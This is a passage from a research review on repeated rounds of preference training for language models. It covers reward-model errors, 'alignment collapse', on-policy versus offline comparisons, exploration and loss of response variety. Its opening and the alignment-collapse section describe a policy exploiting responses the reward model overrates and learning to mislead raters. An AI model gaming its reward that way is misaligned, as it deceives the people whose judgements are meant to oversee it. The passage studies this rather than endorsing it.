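The match is exact because fitting a reward model with a freely adjustable constant term by squared error makes its average score over the policy's responses equal to their average true quality. A policy that raises its score after retraining must therefore also raise true quality. Gauthier and colleagues extend their derivation to pairwise comparisons, where the same two parts appear, but the match is not exact in general because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. In both cases "true quality" means whatever the raters report, so if raters can be misled, the steering term will favour responses that mislead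 them.

The derivation assumes that the reward model has a single best set of parameters and reaches it between policy updates. Neither assumption holds in general for large neural networks, and the paper acknowledges the first limitation.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the steering term can lead to what they call alignment collapse. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and produces more of them, and retraining on those responses reinforces the error. Alignment collapse differs from the loss of variety that Chen and colleagues study, because the policy could still produce a wide range of bad responses.

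Even with the term missing, errors may not grow. If the new labels are accurate, retraining should lower an inflated score, though one round late. That correction fails when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, as in the example with formats. In small-scale tests, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely in this case, and that a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training.

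Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the steering term back into the policy's objective, with an adjustable weight. Calculating the term exactly would take far too much computation for a language model, so they ignore the influence of the rest of the data (by replacing H with the identity matrix) and use the reward model's current parameters. They also consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. With squared error, the term then reduces to a penalty on overrated responses and a bonus for underrated ones.

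This version still requires knowing the true quality of each response. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's latest revision. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 3 to 2.4, the correction is −0.6 times the chosen weight. Lookahead assumes that a falling score is probably still too high. But if 2.4 was the right score, the correction penalizes the policy for an error that retraining has already fixed.

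Neither version creates new candidates. In the language-model experiment below, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the correction affects which one it learns from. Even an accurate correction therefore can't favour a kind of answer that is missing from the eight.

### Testing the remedy

In the first experiment, a response is a point in a ten-dimensional space rather than text. Its true quality is 10 at one target point and falls smoothly with distance from it, to about 3.7 at a distance of 2.2. The reward model is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 small steps, then the reward model receives five new responses and trains on the 50 most recent.

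Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the target, then drifted away as it overoptimised. With foresighted policy optimisation, it reached the target. Gauthier and colleagues report that the result held across several random seeds. The correction in this experiment used the true quality function, which no developer has, so the result supports the explanation more than the remedy.

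In the second experiment, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text classifier of which only the classification head was trained. A second Llama-3.2-1B model, kept frozen, stood in for raters and also generated a reference response for comparison. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the one with the highest selection score. The policy and reward model accumulated updates over four steps before applying them, so each changed about 125 times.

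Gauthier and colleagues then tested the final models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A different model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers without knowing which method had produced them:

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the simulated rater, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
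| Lookahead, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the simulated rater, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version behind the 63% result consults the simulated rater while choosing which response to train on, and standard training does not, so some of its advantage may come from having more of the rater's judgements. A useful extra baseline would give standard training the same number of additional judgements and use them to train the reward model.

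Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. Almost half of the questions ended in a tie, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its share of wins to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both tests account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not for how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

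The win rates also compare the trained models only with each other, not with the model they started from. The corrected models did better, but standard training may also have improved the policy by a smaller amount. So the evidence for a collapse comes mainly from the ten-dimensional experiment.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds mostly correct errors, and Gauthier and colleagues found that they can reinforce them. The language-model experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

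| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four long rounds | 500 short steps |
| Where the policy starts | Initial model, latest policy or a blend | Latest policy |
| Reward model | 70 million or 160 million parameters | Only the classification head learns |
| Candidates | Both from the current policy | One from the policy, one from a fixed model |
| Stand-in for raters | 7-billion-parameter gold model | Llama-3.2-1B |
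| Main comparison | Later rounds against earlier ones | Standard training against a corrected version |

The starting weights are probably the most important difference between the two studies. Gauthier and colleagues never return the policy to its initial state, so their set-up resembles the one condition in which Wolf and colleagues also saw policies get stuck. The optimistic result comes from restarting the policy, which their standard baseline doesn't do.

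Their reward models also had less chance to recover. In the ten-dimensional experiment, the reward model kept only the last ten iterations' responses, which lay close together because the policy explored very little, whereas Wolf and colleagues could pool four rounds. In the language-model experiment, freezing most of the reward model limited what it could learn about the simulated rater's preferences, and Gauthier and colleagues expect problems when learning is limited in this way. The two studies also agree on this point, since larger reward models did better in both.

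Gauthier and colleagues, however, had a fixed model write one response in every pair, so the pairs kept some variety even if the policy lost its own. If on-policy sampling alone caused early errors to persist, their set-up should have been the safer one. The results fit better with the idea that continued weights and weak reward models cause errors to persist.

The studies also use different standards to judge repeated rounds. Several rounds can improve on one round and still fall short of what a policy could achieve if its training took the next reward model into account. The plateau that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds is consistent with this. Running foresighted policy optimisation in their set-up, with and without restarts, would show whether the steering term still helps when the developer resets the policy and pools the comparisons.

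### What a gold reward model leaves out

A gold model gives each response one fixed score. It therefore can't represent two groups of users who want different things, users who grow used to a style after seeing it for months, or majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These simulations can't produce the errors that come from merging the votes of people who disagree, however many rounds they include.

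A gold model's scores for unusual responses may also be wrong, because it has usually been trained on people's comparisons of ordinary responses and has to extrapolate too. At 200 nats from the initial model, part of the fall in gold scores could reflect the gold model's own errors. If its training data contained no replies that speak to a grieving user's faith, its score for such a reply is unreliable, yet the simulation treats it as the truth. Using a one-billion-parameter Llama model to rate another Llama model of the same size adds the risk that the two favour the same familiar kinds of answer. The separate judge reduces that risk in the final test, but not during training.

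Unlike people, a gold model can score answers that the policy never gives, but neither study used this to test for lock-in. Researchers could use a gold model to run the direct test, starting from one model that nearly always uses bullets and another that nearly always uses prose, though the result would hold only for the simulated rater. The experiment would need fairly little compute, since four rounds take Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, plus 18 hours of scoring.

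## Experiments on which responses are compared

Researchers can test whether it matters which responses are compared by training the same model twice, with the same method but different comparisons. The earliest experiments of this kind tested whether developers need to keep collecting comparisons. Later ones tested which responses to compare in each round.

### Fresh comparisons against old ones

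Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The agents normally supplied new clips throughout training. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept repeating the same long rally. An untrained agent rarely scores, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing points than about winning them.

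In this test, a program with access to the true score compared the clips in place of people, making 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Its judgments were always correct, so the failure came from which clips it compared. Christiano and colleagues also had to adjust a bonus for varied behaviour on the robot tasks, because an agent that explores too little may not adapt when the reward model changes.

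Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran the test on language with human raters. They trained OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and asked raters to pick the best of four responses. In the offline condition, all four came from the original model. In the online condition, the current policy supplied new candidates during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the comparisons collected so far. They also showed raters some sets with two responses from the current policy and two from the original model. They did this to measure progress but could also train on the choices, so the online condition was not purely on-policy.

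Collecting new comparisons during training made no real difference on two simple tasks, continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully or with vivid description. With 5,000 comparisons, raters split evenly between the online and offline models on cheerfulness, and preferred the online one by 52 to 48 on description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. The original model's samples probably also covered the relevant range of text, since a model trained on a lot of fiction already writes both cheerful and gloomy sentences. The trained policies stayed within about 10 nats of the original model, so the first reward model did not have to extrapolate far.

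For summarization, by contrast, raters preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's by 64 to 36 for Reddit posts and by 65 to 35 for news articles, with 60,000 comparisons. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. The offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Three raters judged each of 1,024 texts, which is enough to show which of two particular models people prefer. But training the same model again can give a noticeably different result, and the researchers could not afford many repeats with human raters. On the Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on 30,000 comparisons to the one trained on 60,000, by 60 to 40. If chance can produce a gap that large in the wrong direction, it could account for much of the gap between online and offline. The finding is more credible because the advantage appeared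 on both datasets.

Ziegler and colleagues also explain why developers came to work in rounds. Collecting comparisons continuously made the software complicated and errors hard to trace. It also weakened quality control, because the reward model could be trained on a careless rater's choices before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting a batch, training the policy against a frozen reward model, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

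In 2022, Anthropic compared models trained with and without data from its online rounds. The first comparison favoured the models trained with this data, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment, limited to helpfulness, that trained two policies with identical settings. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons in the base dataset, most of them between the original assistant's responses. The other learned from the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base dataset, responses filtered by an early preference model, and the online rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

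This shows that the gain did not come only from more data. It doesn't show that purely on-policy data would have done as well, because two thirds of the mixture came from elsewhere, and the filtered responses may have accounted for part of the gain. The crowdworkers who supplied the later comparisons may also have been better at the job. The experiment measured which policy people preferred, not how varied its responses were, so a policy could win while giving everyone the same kind of answer.

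### Choosing a second response to learn from

New responses sampled from the current policy are not necessarily informative to compare. Xiong and colleagues propose using two policies in each round, one to produce the best possible responses and the other to explore less familiar ones.

Each round begins by fitting a reward model to all the comparisons so far. Two policies then supply one response each to every prompt, and raters choose between the two responses. The first policy, the main agent, maximises the modelled reward minus the usual KL penalty. The second, the enhancer, is meant to differ from the main agent in ways that past comparisons have not tested.

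To measure what past comparisons have tested, the method describes each response by a list of features, φ, such as its format and length. It then builds a matrix from the differences between paired responses:

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{past pairs}} (\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top}$$

Here m is the number of pairs per round, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. A feature that often differed within pairs has a large entry. The uncertainty about a possible enhancer π′, compared with the main agent π₁, is

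$$U(\pi') = b\,\sqrt{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}, \qquad d=\phi(x,\pi')-\phi(x,\pi_1)$$

where φ(x, π) is the average of the features over a policy's responses and b is a constant. The inverse matrix makes U large for differences that raters have seldom judged.

Suppose an assistant uses bullets 98% of the time, and half of its answers are long. After one round, about 4% of pairs differ in format and 50% differ in length. If λ is negligible and the two features are unrelated, switching from bullets to prose is about 3.6 times as uncertain as switching from long answers to short ones. The enhancer's objective therefore strongly favours prose.

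The enhancer's KL distance from the main agent, multiplied by the penalty weight, may not exceed U, so the enhancer can move further away only where it would learn more from raters' choices. This limit does not rule out rare answers. An enhancer that writes only prose is 3.9 nats from the main agent if the main agent uses prose once in 50 answers, and 11.5 nats if it does so once in 100,000. The uncertainty grows much faster as mixed pairs become rarer, in proportion to the inverse square root of their number, until λ caps it.

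Xiong and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, a limited number of rounds produces at least one policy close to the best possible one, even if the developer starts without varied data. If the developer does have a varied dataset, the enhancer can be the reference policy, which is usually the initial model. Raters would then compare the newest model's responses with the initial model's in every round.

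The guarantee has two gaps that matter for lock-in. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so nothing directs the enhancer to explore differences in other features. The KL penalty for moving away from the initial model also still applies to the best possible policy, so exploration can reveal that raters prefer prose without removing the pull towards bullets.

### What exploration has meant in practice

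A neural network has no fixed list of features, so there is no exact formula for its uncertainty. Dong and colleagues used a simpler rule to choose which responses to compare. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They dropped the pair if the two were the same. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

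As in Qwen 2's second stage, no person chose between these responses. The reward model, trained on public preference datasets, selected each pair and labelled the winner. The rule selects the pair that the reward model ranks with the most confidence, which is nearly the opposite of selecting pairs it ranks with the least confidence. Sampling eight responses improves coverage, but if an assistant uses prose only 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% of these sets will contain a prose response.

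The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's responses with reference responses. The same starting model scored 22.5% after ordinary DPO and 10.2% before any preference training. These scores depend heavily on the judge's settings, and the final model scored 37.2% under a different configuration. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using fresh responses and how much came from pairing the best with the worst.

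Dong and colleagues noticed that the trained model's responses had become much longer. They suspected that the cause was the reward model, which scored the responses in every round and tended to give slightly higher scores to long ones.

Dong and colleagues started each round from the latest policy instead of the initial model, which halved the training time, and they saw no loss of performance. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the same choice led to policies that never recovered. Dong and colleagues used DPO with a fixed reference and a fairly strong KL penalty, and trained for only three short rounds, so their policy may never have moved far enough to get stuck.

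Other researchers have added an exploration bonus to the training loss itself. Dong and colleagues describe several such methods from 2024, which modify iterative DPO to favour more optimistic models. An optimistic model rates unfamiliar answers as if they were good, and the next round of comparisons can show whether they are.

Uncertainty estimates can also be a poor guide to which pairs to compare. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked for comparisons of the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Reward models may disagree on a pair because it is confusing rather than informative.

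Deliberate exploration may not always be necessary. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that ordinary on-policy DPO improves its own coverage if the batches are large enough. Each round produces a policy closer to the target, and that policy's responses make the next round more accurate. The paper also proves that a method that compares only the starting model's responses can do far worse.

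In the earlier example, an assistant that writes prose 2% of the time produces about 39 mixed pairs in a thousand. If training on those pairs raises the rate to 13%, the next thousand will contain about 226. But the first batch must contain some mixed pairs for the rate to start rising, so what counts as "large enough" depends on how strong the early habit is.

### Keeping variety over six rounds

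Some researchers have tried to preserve the policy's variety directly. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) did this for mathematics in *DIVE*. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, for up to six rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. In each round the latest model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to each problem, and an answer checker sorted them into right and wrong. The researchers then formed up to five pairs per problem, each with a right and a wrong solution.

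Variety fell in every round with this ordinary procedure. To prevent that, Qin and colleagues kept the solutions from all earlier rounds in the pool. They also discarded extreme outliers, which tended to be poor solutions, and then built the training set by repeatedly adding whichever solution made it most varied.

These are the results with 50 solutions per problem, each from the method's best round. Wording variety is based on the number of distinct word sequences in the correct solutions, and accuracy is for a single attempt:

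| Method | GSM8K variety | GSM8K accuracy | MATH variety | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | 0.309 | 71.8% | 0.612 | 18.6% |
| Keep old solutions | 0.348 | 71.6% | 0.635 | 19.0% |
| Select for variety | 0.440 | 71.6% | 0.694 | 18.8% |
| Both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 0.692 | 19.4% |

Using both methods raised variety by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH, without lowering accuracy. Most of the gain came from selection. A larger pool alone did not help, since ordinary training with 50 solutions per problem left the model less varied than with 10.

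The extra variety was less clearly useful. Qin and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 50 attempts was correct. Both methods scored 97.2% on GSM8K and 58.6% on MATH, slightly below the 97.5% and 60.6% for ordinary rounds, so the wider range of solutions did not help the models solve more problems. These scores hardly changed over the six rounds under any method, which suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already find.

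In one test, Qin and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the pool from 10 solutions per problem in the first round to 60 in the sixth. One kept the old solutions and added to them, and the other drew a larger new set from the latest model each round. Keeping the old solutions preserved more variety and needed 60 samples per problem in total instead of 210. Qin and colleagues conclude that variety lost in early rounds is hard to recover by sampling more later.

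This result supports the idea that a policy can lose behaviours it won't easily regain. But it is evidence of concentration rather than lock-in, because the answer checker scores all correct solutions equally and nobody asked whether people missed the ones that disappeared. The set-up also made recovery difficult, since each round started from the latest weights and used the latest model as the reference policy, so nothing pulled the model back towards its earlier, more varied behaviour.

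The variety of correct solutions fell most on easy problems. It fell by 44% on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time and by 20% on those it solved less than 20% of the time. Meta saw a similar pattern in Llama 2, where variety fell more on factual questions than on creative ones. Even when a question has only one right answer, this loss of variety could lock in the style in which an assistant gives it.

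### When a model's own responses are a poor start

On-policy comparisons don't help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, a model learned either from its own responses or from those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. PairRM, a small AI preference model, made all the choices, so the two kinds of data reflected the same preferences. The researchers then measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

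| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset | Dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.5% |

Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already trained on preferences, did best when trained on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had no earlier preference training, did best when trained first on the dataset and then on its own responses. Phi-2, a smaller model, got worse in its first round on its own responses.

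Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality and variety of the candidate responses. A weak model rarely writes a very good answer, so choosing between two of its responses reveals little about what good answers look like. A varied dataset provides that information, and once the model has learned from it, its own responses are good enough for finer comparisons.

They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did, while the dataset raised it by 12.7. After a first round on the dataset, a second round on Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, while another round on the dataset added only 3.0. The dataset probably helped more at the start because its responses were more varied, not merely because they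 came from a source other than Zephyr.

The first round also had an effect that lasted at least until the end of the second. In the second round, two copies of Zephyr learned from their own responses, with the same preference model making the choices. The copy that had trained on the dataset in the first round reached 33.3%, and the copy that had trained on its own responses reached 19.2%. The copies also still differed in answer length. The original Zephyr gave short answers. By the end, the copy trained only on its own responses wrote answers about twice as long as the original's, and the other copy wrote answers about three times as long.

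This is evidence of path dependence, and the AI judge clearly preferred one of the results, but two rounds are too few to show lock-in. The copy trained on its own responses gained 5.6 points in the first round and 5.5 in the second, so it was still improving steadily when the experiment ended. Starting on-policy also held back only the weaker model. Llama-3, the stronger one, finished better when its first round used its own responses, by 44.5% to 40.6%.

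The effect also depends on the training method. With SLiC-HF, a relative of DPO, Zephyr's gap was smaller, at 25.3% against 19.9%. Llama-3's win rate with SLiC-HF fell sharply to 12.7% when it learned from the dataset and then from its own responses, although the same sequence had worked well with DPO.

Sun and colleagues propose deciding when to switch by having the preference model compare the policy's responses with the dataset's, then using whichever wins more often. With DPO, this rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases across five models. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where the rule favoured another on-policy round but the dataset would have helped more.

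A developer worried about lock-in could ask human raters to make the same comparison. But the rule depends on overall quality, so it could miss the absence of a single style. For example, a policy whose responses win 60% of the time might never write the plain sentence that many raters would have liked best.

Developers can combine sources of responses in a single round. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy responses before training and mixes the resulting pairs into an existing dataset. The developer then doesn't need a judge available throughout training. The data also keeps some outside responses, much as Anthropic's mixture kept earlier responses. Negatively correlated sampling instead makes the current model produce a more varied set.

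### Two starting models, one group of raters

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues came close to testing directly for lock-in, although they were studying something else. They trained two summarisers on 60,000 human comparisons, one starting from GPT-2 and the other from a version of GPT-2 that had already learned from human-written summaries. The model that started from plain GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, compared with 6% and 30% for the other model.

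Raters preferred the copying model's summaries by 80 to 20 on Reddit posts and 74 to 26 on news. The model that started from human-written summaries had therefore ended up with a style raters liked much less, which counts as getting stuck by the standard of the direct test.

The copying model may not have been stuck on worse behaviour, because its summaries were more accurate than the other model's. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found 26 and 29 of the copying model's accurate, compared with 11 and 20 of the other model's. They suspected that raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since raters also preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts.

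Before the comparisons began, the two starting models copied the opening words of a news article about equally often, in 10.4% of summaries for plain GPT-2 and 9.4% for the other. The final figures were 77.6% and 16.6%. A lack of coverage probably doesn't explain this difference. At the starting rates, about a third of the sets of four would contain at least one summary with a copied opening, so raters had plenty of chances to reward it. The KL penalty is a more likely cause, if it held each model near its own starting point. The difference may also be due to chance, given how much repeated runs varied.

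To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the direct test and follow it over several rounds, which none of these researchers did. One pair of runs could test the effect of the penalty by giving both models the same reference policy. In another pair, each candidate set could include a response from the other model. If the difference between the models disappeared only in the second pair, the missing candidates would have caused it to persist.

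## Surveys: what people prefer against what models offer

Researchers must offer people a wider choice to learn whether ordinary candidate sets leave out responses that people want. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with 15,000 people and compared their choices with the responses of 21 language models. They then tested whether a model could learn the same preferences from ordinary candidate sets.

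### What people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short responses to each. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for different perspectives on a particular value, then hand-picked two opposing responses and a balanced one.

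For 70% of the prompts, the value was one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The second runs from survival values (a priority on economic and physical security, along with low trust and tolerance) to self-expression values (such as autonomy, equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions).

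In everyday conversation these differences are fairly mild. If a user is procrastinating and wants to chat, the traditional response praises hard work and offers to draw up a schedule. The secular-rational response recommends self-compassion, and the balanced one agrees to chat but suggests setting a timer.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries the averages centred on the middle, with many people towards each end of both dimensions. The countries differed little, although the same dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers suspect this is because their prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics.

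These scores exclude every choice of the default answer, which people picked about half the time, compared with the quarter expected from random picking. The rate was 61% in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. Excluding it makes sense for measuring people's values, but it also removes the choices that favoured what the model already does. With the default included, scores shift towards self-expression, though many people still lean towards survival values and the traditional dimension stays balanced.

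### What the models offered

The 21 models wrote free-form answers to the same prompts. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were new in early 2025. GPT-4o judged which side of the survey's balanced response each answer fell on. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% on the survival dimension. In English, almost every model's average was on the secular-rational side of the first dimension and the self-expression side of the second. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, with more spread. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

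Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as matched if both of the person's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on the same dimension.

The other 59% would not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The calculation leaves out the times people chose the default, and each person's score rests on very few choices. Someone who saw 20 prompts saw about 14 on these two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left per dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the curated responses, about 40% of people with three choices per dimension would have scored 0.5 or more on both. So some of the variation between people is probably chance. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of their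 prompts would show how much of the variation is stable.

The scoring may also exaggerate how far the models are from the middle. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response scores 1, the same as a strongly secular answer.

Coverage avoids the problem of noisy individual scores. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four independent responses at a temperature of 1. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase coverage within the range they tested, from 0 to 1. More randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily produce more variety in values. In one set from GPT-4o, all four replies to the procrastinating user began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

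Whether larger sets would help depends on how the traditional responses are distributed across prompts, which the averages don't show. If each response had a 4% chance of being traditional on every prompt, about 15% of sets of four would contain at least one, and so would about half of sets of 16. But if a model always answered traditionally on 15% of prompts and never on the rest, larger sets would not raise that share.

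### Asking for different answers together

Negatively correlated sampling addresses this by generating the candidates together. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any. This raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. Coverage also rose at the opposite end of both dimensions. GPT-4o's four replies to the procrastinating user now included one that recommended starting the task for five minutes and another that said life isn't all about productivity.

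The models could therefore write the missing responses, but rarely did so by default. Based on the results in Hindi, the researchers suggest that a developer might also get more variety by asking a model the question in one language and translating its answer into another.

### Whether a model can learn the hidden preference

For the learning experiment, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. PRISM's creators encouraged people to discuss values and controversial subjects, so its prompts should bring out disagreement. The researchers used 5,463 opening prompts for training and 608 for testing, and compared three kinds of candidate set:

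- four independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B
- PRISM's original responses, sampled independently from 21 models
- four negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B

A GPT-4o judge then chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, simulating a rater who cared only about that value. The researchers repeated this for all four values and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on the choices.

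They tried four methods. The simplest put ten prompts with their preferred responses into the model's instructions. The second fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses. The third added DPO, and the fourth added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. The judge then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

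These are the average win rates for the three fine-tuning methods and both models:

| Value the judge preferred | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

One model sampled for variety did much better than independent samples from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise in win rate from near chance to around 70–90%. That fits 16 of the 24 models fine-tuned on negatively correlated sets. Seven did worse, most of them trained for secular-rational values, where the original models had less room to improve. Some models also learned from independent samples, with win rates of up to 68%.

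Putting examples in the instructions was less reliable. With negatively correlated examples, the two models had win rates of 77% and 86% for self-expression values, but the smaller model's win rate for survival values was only 43%. This was the only one of 32 cases where PRISM's original responses worked better.

Training Llama-3.3-70B with DPO on independent samples of its own responses amounts to a single on-policy round. Its win rate for traditional values was 50% after this training, compared with 82% after DPO on negatively correlated samples.

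It is surprising that the model learned nothing from its own responses if even a few of them were traditional. Many of the sets probably contained four responses too similar for the judge to choose between. The researchers broke ties at random, so these sets would have added noise that drowned out the few informative ones. Meta had discarded comparisons with weak preferences when it trained Llama 3. Doing the same here might have recovered some of the hidden preference without new candidates.

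### What the shared judge rules out

The same judge labelled the training data and evaluated the results, which helps to isolate the effect of the candidates. If one judge had chosen the responses and another had evaluated the models, a poor result might have meant only that the two disagreed about what counts as traditional. With a single judge, training and testing use the same standard, so the experiment shows whether a model can learn that standard from a given kind of candidate set, even if the judge has an odd idea of traditional values.

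PRISM's original responses were also shorter, with a limit of 256 tokens, although the researchers applied the same limit and instructions when they evaluated models trained on them. The comparison between the two Llama-3.3-70B sets doesn't have this problem.

The KL penalty in GRPO also varied. Models trained on independently sampled sets tended to collapse, and some trained on PRISM's responses answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger penalty with independent samples, which also kept those models closer to their starting point. But negatively correlated sampling did better even when the penalties were equal. For traditional values in the smaller model, for example, its win rate was 83%, compared with 51% for independent sampling. It had the same advantage in fine-tuning on preferred responses alone, which uses no KL penalty.

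The experiment doesn't show whether people would like the trained models. The judge assessed one value at a time and ignored helpfulness. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one model trained on negatively correlated samples replied as a "budget-conscious consumer" shopping for a family. This might express the intended value, but a user might find the claim strange coming from an assistant. Human raters also care about many qualities at once and are less consistent than the judge, so a developer would probably need more data to learn the same preference from them.

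### One collection is not a series of rounds

The researchers collected all the candidate responses once, from finished models. The results therefore show that narrow candidate sets can hide a preference at one point in training, but they don't show that repeated rounds made the sets narrow. The models might have leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values before anyone compared their responses, because of their training text or the examples developers wrote for them. Developers' instructions to raters could also have encouraged the lean during the rounds.

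A developer could tell these explanations apart by measuring the coverage of traditional responses after each round. A fall from half of the sets to 15% would mean that the rounds had reduced coverage, while a steady 15% would mean that they had failed to increase it. Either result could fit lock-in, but only if raters would have chosen the traditional responses had they seen them more often.

The survey evidence on that point is mixed. Many people chose traditional or survival responses when these were offered, so ordinary comparisons probably miss some preferences. But the default answer was the most popular option overall, and in the United States it won a clear majority of choices. A single reward model trained on those choices would probably still favour the default on most prompts, so wider candidate sets would help most if the developer wanted to give different users different responses.

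### How the options shape the answers

A comparison is a kind of closed question, which *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (Martin, 2006) defines as one that offers response categories. These categories affect what people appear to think. Schuman and Presser asked Americans what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, and 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only 4.6% mentioned it when they had to come up with their own answers.

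This supports the concern about narrow candidate sets, since a list without "to think for themselves" would have hidden a very popular answer. Pew Research Center advises that closed questions include all reasonable responses, and two samples from the same model may fall well short of that. But the experiment also raises a doubt about the survey of 15,000 people, because someone may choose a traditional response from a list of four without ever having wanted one, just as most people who chose "to think for themselves" might not have thought of it without the list.

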